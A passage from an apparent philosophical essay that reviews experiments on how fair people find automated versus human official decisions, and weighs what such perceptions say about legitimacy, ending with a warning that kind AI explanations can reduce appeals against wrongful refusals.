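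The first and third rows show that participants thought a human who usually just followed the algorithm was about as fair as one who did all the work. Perhaps they were willing to let officials delegate routine cases. But the result should worry people who want human involvement to be more than a formality, because if nominal involvement satisfies the public, a government could get most of the approval while leaving nearly all the decisions to the algorithm.

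### Reasons and appeals

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters. The letters gave decisions on an asylum seeker's application to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a nursery place, and a student's application for a master's course. Each letter carried either a human's signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated.

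Some letters gave no reasons, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some named the general criteria. The most specific letters either explained what had decided the case or said what would have led to a different result. For example, the mother might learn that the nurseries she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered nurseries further away.

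When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the automated decision about 0.6 points lower than the human one on a seven-point scale. Reasons specific to the case shrank the gap to about 0.2 points. The gap was no longer statistically significant in the student's and the asylum seeker's cases, and it almost disappeared in the student's. Getting an explanation mattered more to these participants than having a human decide, since an automated letter that explained what had decided the case scored over 0.6 points higher than a human letter with no reasons.

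That is encouraging for an agency that wants to use AI, but the explanations were part of the fictional scenario, and participants could not tell whether the stated reason was the real one. They also rated the fairness of the decision and the treatment of the applicant very similarly, so the experiment does not cleanly separate process from result. People who learn that the nurseries were full may find the refusal itself more reasonable.

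In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 participants read about Kim, whose bank had turned down her loan application. The study simultaneously varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the algorithm, and whether she had a right to appeal.

Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and a right to appeal made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight seemed to make no difference to how fair they thought the procedure was. The results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. There were even signs that people thought oversight made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

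This seems to conflict with the finding that people like a human who does her own analysis, but an expert who checks for mistakes has a different role from an official who studies every case. The loan experiment also had only 267 participants, which may be too few to detect differences of the size that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found with 1,598.

Even with a right to appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated her voice at −1.84 without a right to appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. So people can recognise that a procedure allows mistakes to be corrected and still think it gives those affected little say. Participants seem to have distinguished between being able to contest a decision and being heard before it is made.

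### Preferring the decider one can charm

For *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying for two jobs, one where a personnel manager chose the successful candidate and one where an AI did. About 77% preferred the manager, even though participants thought the AI would be more impartial.

The participants also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". If that was the usual reason, they preferred the human because they hoped to influence him in their favour. Their preference would then be weaker evidence that people want a human to consider their case even if the decision is less impartial.

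A second experiment supports this reading. Its 369 participants chose between an impartial AI and a human with a known bias, in decisions about jobs, university places and loans:

- When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human.
- When he was biased against them, 19% did.
- When they didn't know which way the bias went, 37% did.

People were asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, and this wording encouraged them to think about results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what they would think fair for everybody, but it shows that many people will pick a biased decider who is likely to help them.

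Many people prefer a human interviewer even when they have reason to expect him to be biased against them. In a third experiment, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Of the respected managers, 19% wanted the AI to interview them, compared with 41% of those looked down on. Most of the second group still chose the human, perhaps because they hoped to win him over or did not fully believe that he would hold their old job against them.

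Some groups have more experience of human bias than others. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested few local officers were Black. The participants may have wanted fewer mistakes, or they may have wanted not to be subject to an officer's will. Republican political philosophers would consider the second a good reason, but the preference for cameras doesn't show which reason participants had.

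### Telling people how accurate the algorithm is

Only experiments that fix or vary the algorithm's accuracy can come close to testing the reliable-AI assumption. Some do tell participants how accurate the algorithm is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that in Wang's 2018 experiments on bail, people disliked an algorithm compared with expert decision-makers, but learning how accurate a procedure was affected how fair they thought it was. This suggests that at least part of the dislike came from doubt about the algorithm's results.

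Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a tendency to prefer human deciders even when there is evidence that the algorithm does at least as well (Henning and Langenbach). In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them rely on a statistical model or on a human. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to use it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

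The participants wanted to earn money, and whoever made the forecast had no authority over anyone, so this is not an example of people giving up better results for a better process. They probably expected the model to do worse in future than its record suggested. Showing people a good record is therefore not enough to convince them that an AI is reliable, and an experiment also has to check whether they believe it is.

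A better test might tell participants that an official decides 80 out of 100 benefit claims correctly, while an AI gets 80, 90 or 99 right. Participants would rate the fairness of each and bet on how many cases the AI will get right, so that the researchers can tell whether they believed the figures. Suppose the AI's fairness rating is 0.6 points below the official's when both get 80 right. If the gap falls to 0.3 when the AI gets 90 right and disappears at 99, people were mostly worried about mistakes. If it falls to 0.4 and stays there, some objection to the process probably remains, at least among those whose bets show they believed the figures.

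Even this experiment would work only where people accept the standard for a correct decision. In the nursery case, participants might disagree about whether a short walk for one family matters more than an early place for another, and so could object to the result without doubting the AI's accuracy.

### When the algorithm can talk

The "computer algorithm" in most of these stories sorts files or calculates a risk. A language model can ask Eldridge how his back is, rephrase his reply, and answer his questions about the refusal. People's reactions to the algorithms in these stories may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to it.

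In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a situation in their lives and then received a reply. They felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from other people, but less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI. Their belief about the writer therefore mattered apart from the words, and in this respect the second effect resembles the case of the two villages.

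In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral and more trustworthy than that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", without knowing which was which. An AI that writes like GPT-4o would probably lose less support for sounding mechanical.

Neither study gave the AI any power over people. Someone who likes an AI's advice about a quarrel with her sister is still free to ignore it, which she couldn't do with a decision to stop her benefits. People in the advice study also didn't know that an AI was speaking, so they had no chance to object to it, and the study therefore doesn't test what the experiments on voice and human involvement test. And a model may make people feel heard even when what they tell it can't affect the decision.

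### From feeling fair to having the right to decide

A decision-maker is legitimate if it has the right to decide, and has perceived legitimacy if people believe that it does. Ratings of fairness don't directly measure even perceived legitimacy, since someone can think an official behaved fairly and still doubt that he had the right to decide. An argument that uses these experiments to support a claim about legitimacy therefore needs a premise about why people's reactions matter morally.

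People can favour a decision-maker without giving him a right to decide. The 63% who chose a human biased in their favour did not give him a right to hand out university places. The political surveys offer a more serious example. The correlation between fair procedures and political support was .475 in authoritarian and partly authoritarian countries and .412 in democracies, though Gulevich and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Citizens who think a dictator's officials treat them fairly may support him more, but few people would think this gives him a right to rule.

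Perceptions still affect results. If people refuse to follow an AI's water schedule because they think it unfair, crops will die, and an instrumentalist has to count that loss. He might therefore keep a human in charge or spend money on better explanations. His reason would disappear if people's attitudes changed, whereas a reason based on what officials owe people might not.

Some accounts of process value make people's attitudes part of the value itself. Scanlon's symbolic value depends on social conventions, which a survey could help identify. A survey could also uncover objections that philosophers have overlooked. On Estlund's theory, though, someone would still have to judge which objections come from qualified points of view, and counting how many people share an objection wouldn't settle that.

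The experiments can also help check philosophers' intuitions. A philosopher may feel that something is missing in the second village because they secretly doubt that its AI is reliable. That explanation would be less convincing if thousands of people with no theory to defend still felt this after betting that the AI would be right. They could still be mistaken, as large majorities have been about who should vote.

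People's reactions may change a good deal as they become more familiar with AI decisions. Moritz cites a proposal that trust in algorithms develops over time, and few people have yet had an AI decide anything important about them. The finding that average age made no difference is weak evidence about this, because participants in the larger analysis were 34 on average, and young adults in 2020 had hardly more experience of AI judges than older people did. Familiarity could also make people less trusting if they learn about an AI through its mistakes.

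If people got used to AI decisions, only some objections to them would lose their force. Scanlon's symbolic objection might, because it depends on convention. But the AI's owners would still have just as much power over people, and claimants would still not get a hearing, even if they no longer expected one.

An agency can also use these findings to win acceptance for bad decisions. Henning and Langenbach found that telling applicants that the authority had followed the applicable regulations made its decisions seem fairer, by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones, even though this statement doesn't explain the decision. In the student's case, when a human had signed the letter, people thought it was as fair as a specific reason. Given this and the finding that students liked having a say even after the experimenter had set the goal, it seems possible to make a procedure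 feel much fairer without giving anyone more influence or a better reason.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people a year. Its letters are curt, and 30 of those people are angry enough to appeal and win. The agency then brings in an AI that listens patiently to everyone after the decision and writes a kind letter. Now only 10 appeal and win. Satisfaction goes up and complaints go down, but the number of people who wrongly go without benefits rises from 20 to 40. A more reliable AI would wrongly refuse fewer people, but those people would be just as likely to accept the refusal.

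Someone who has lost her benefits is better off with a kind explanation than a curt one, provided it is true and tells her how to appeal. But the agency can't use her gratitude as evidence that it decided correctly or gave her a real hearing. To find that out, it would have to re-examine a random sample of its refusals, including cases where the person thanked it.
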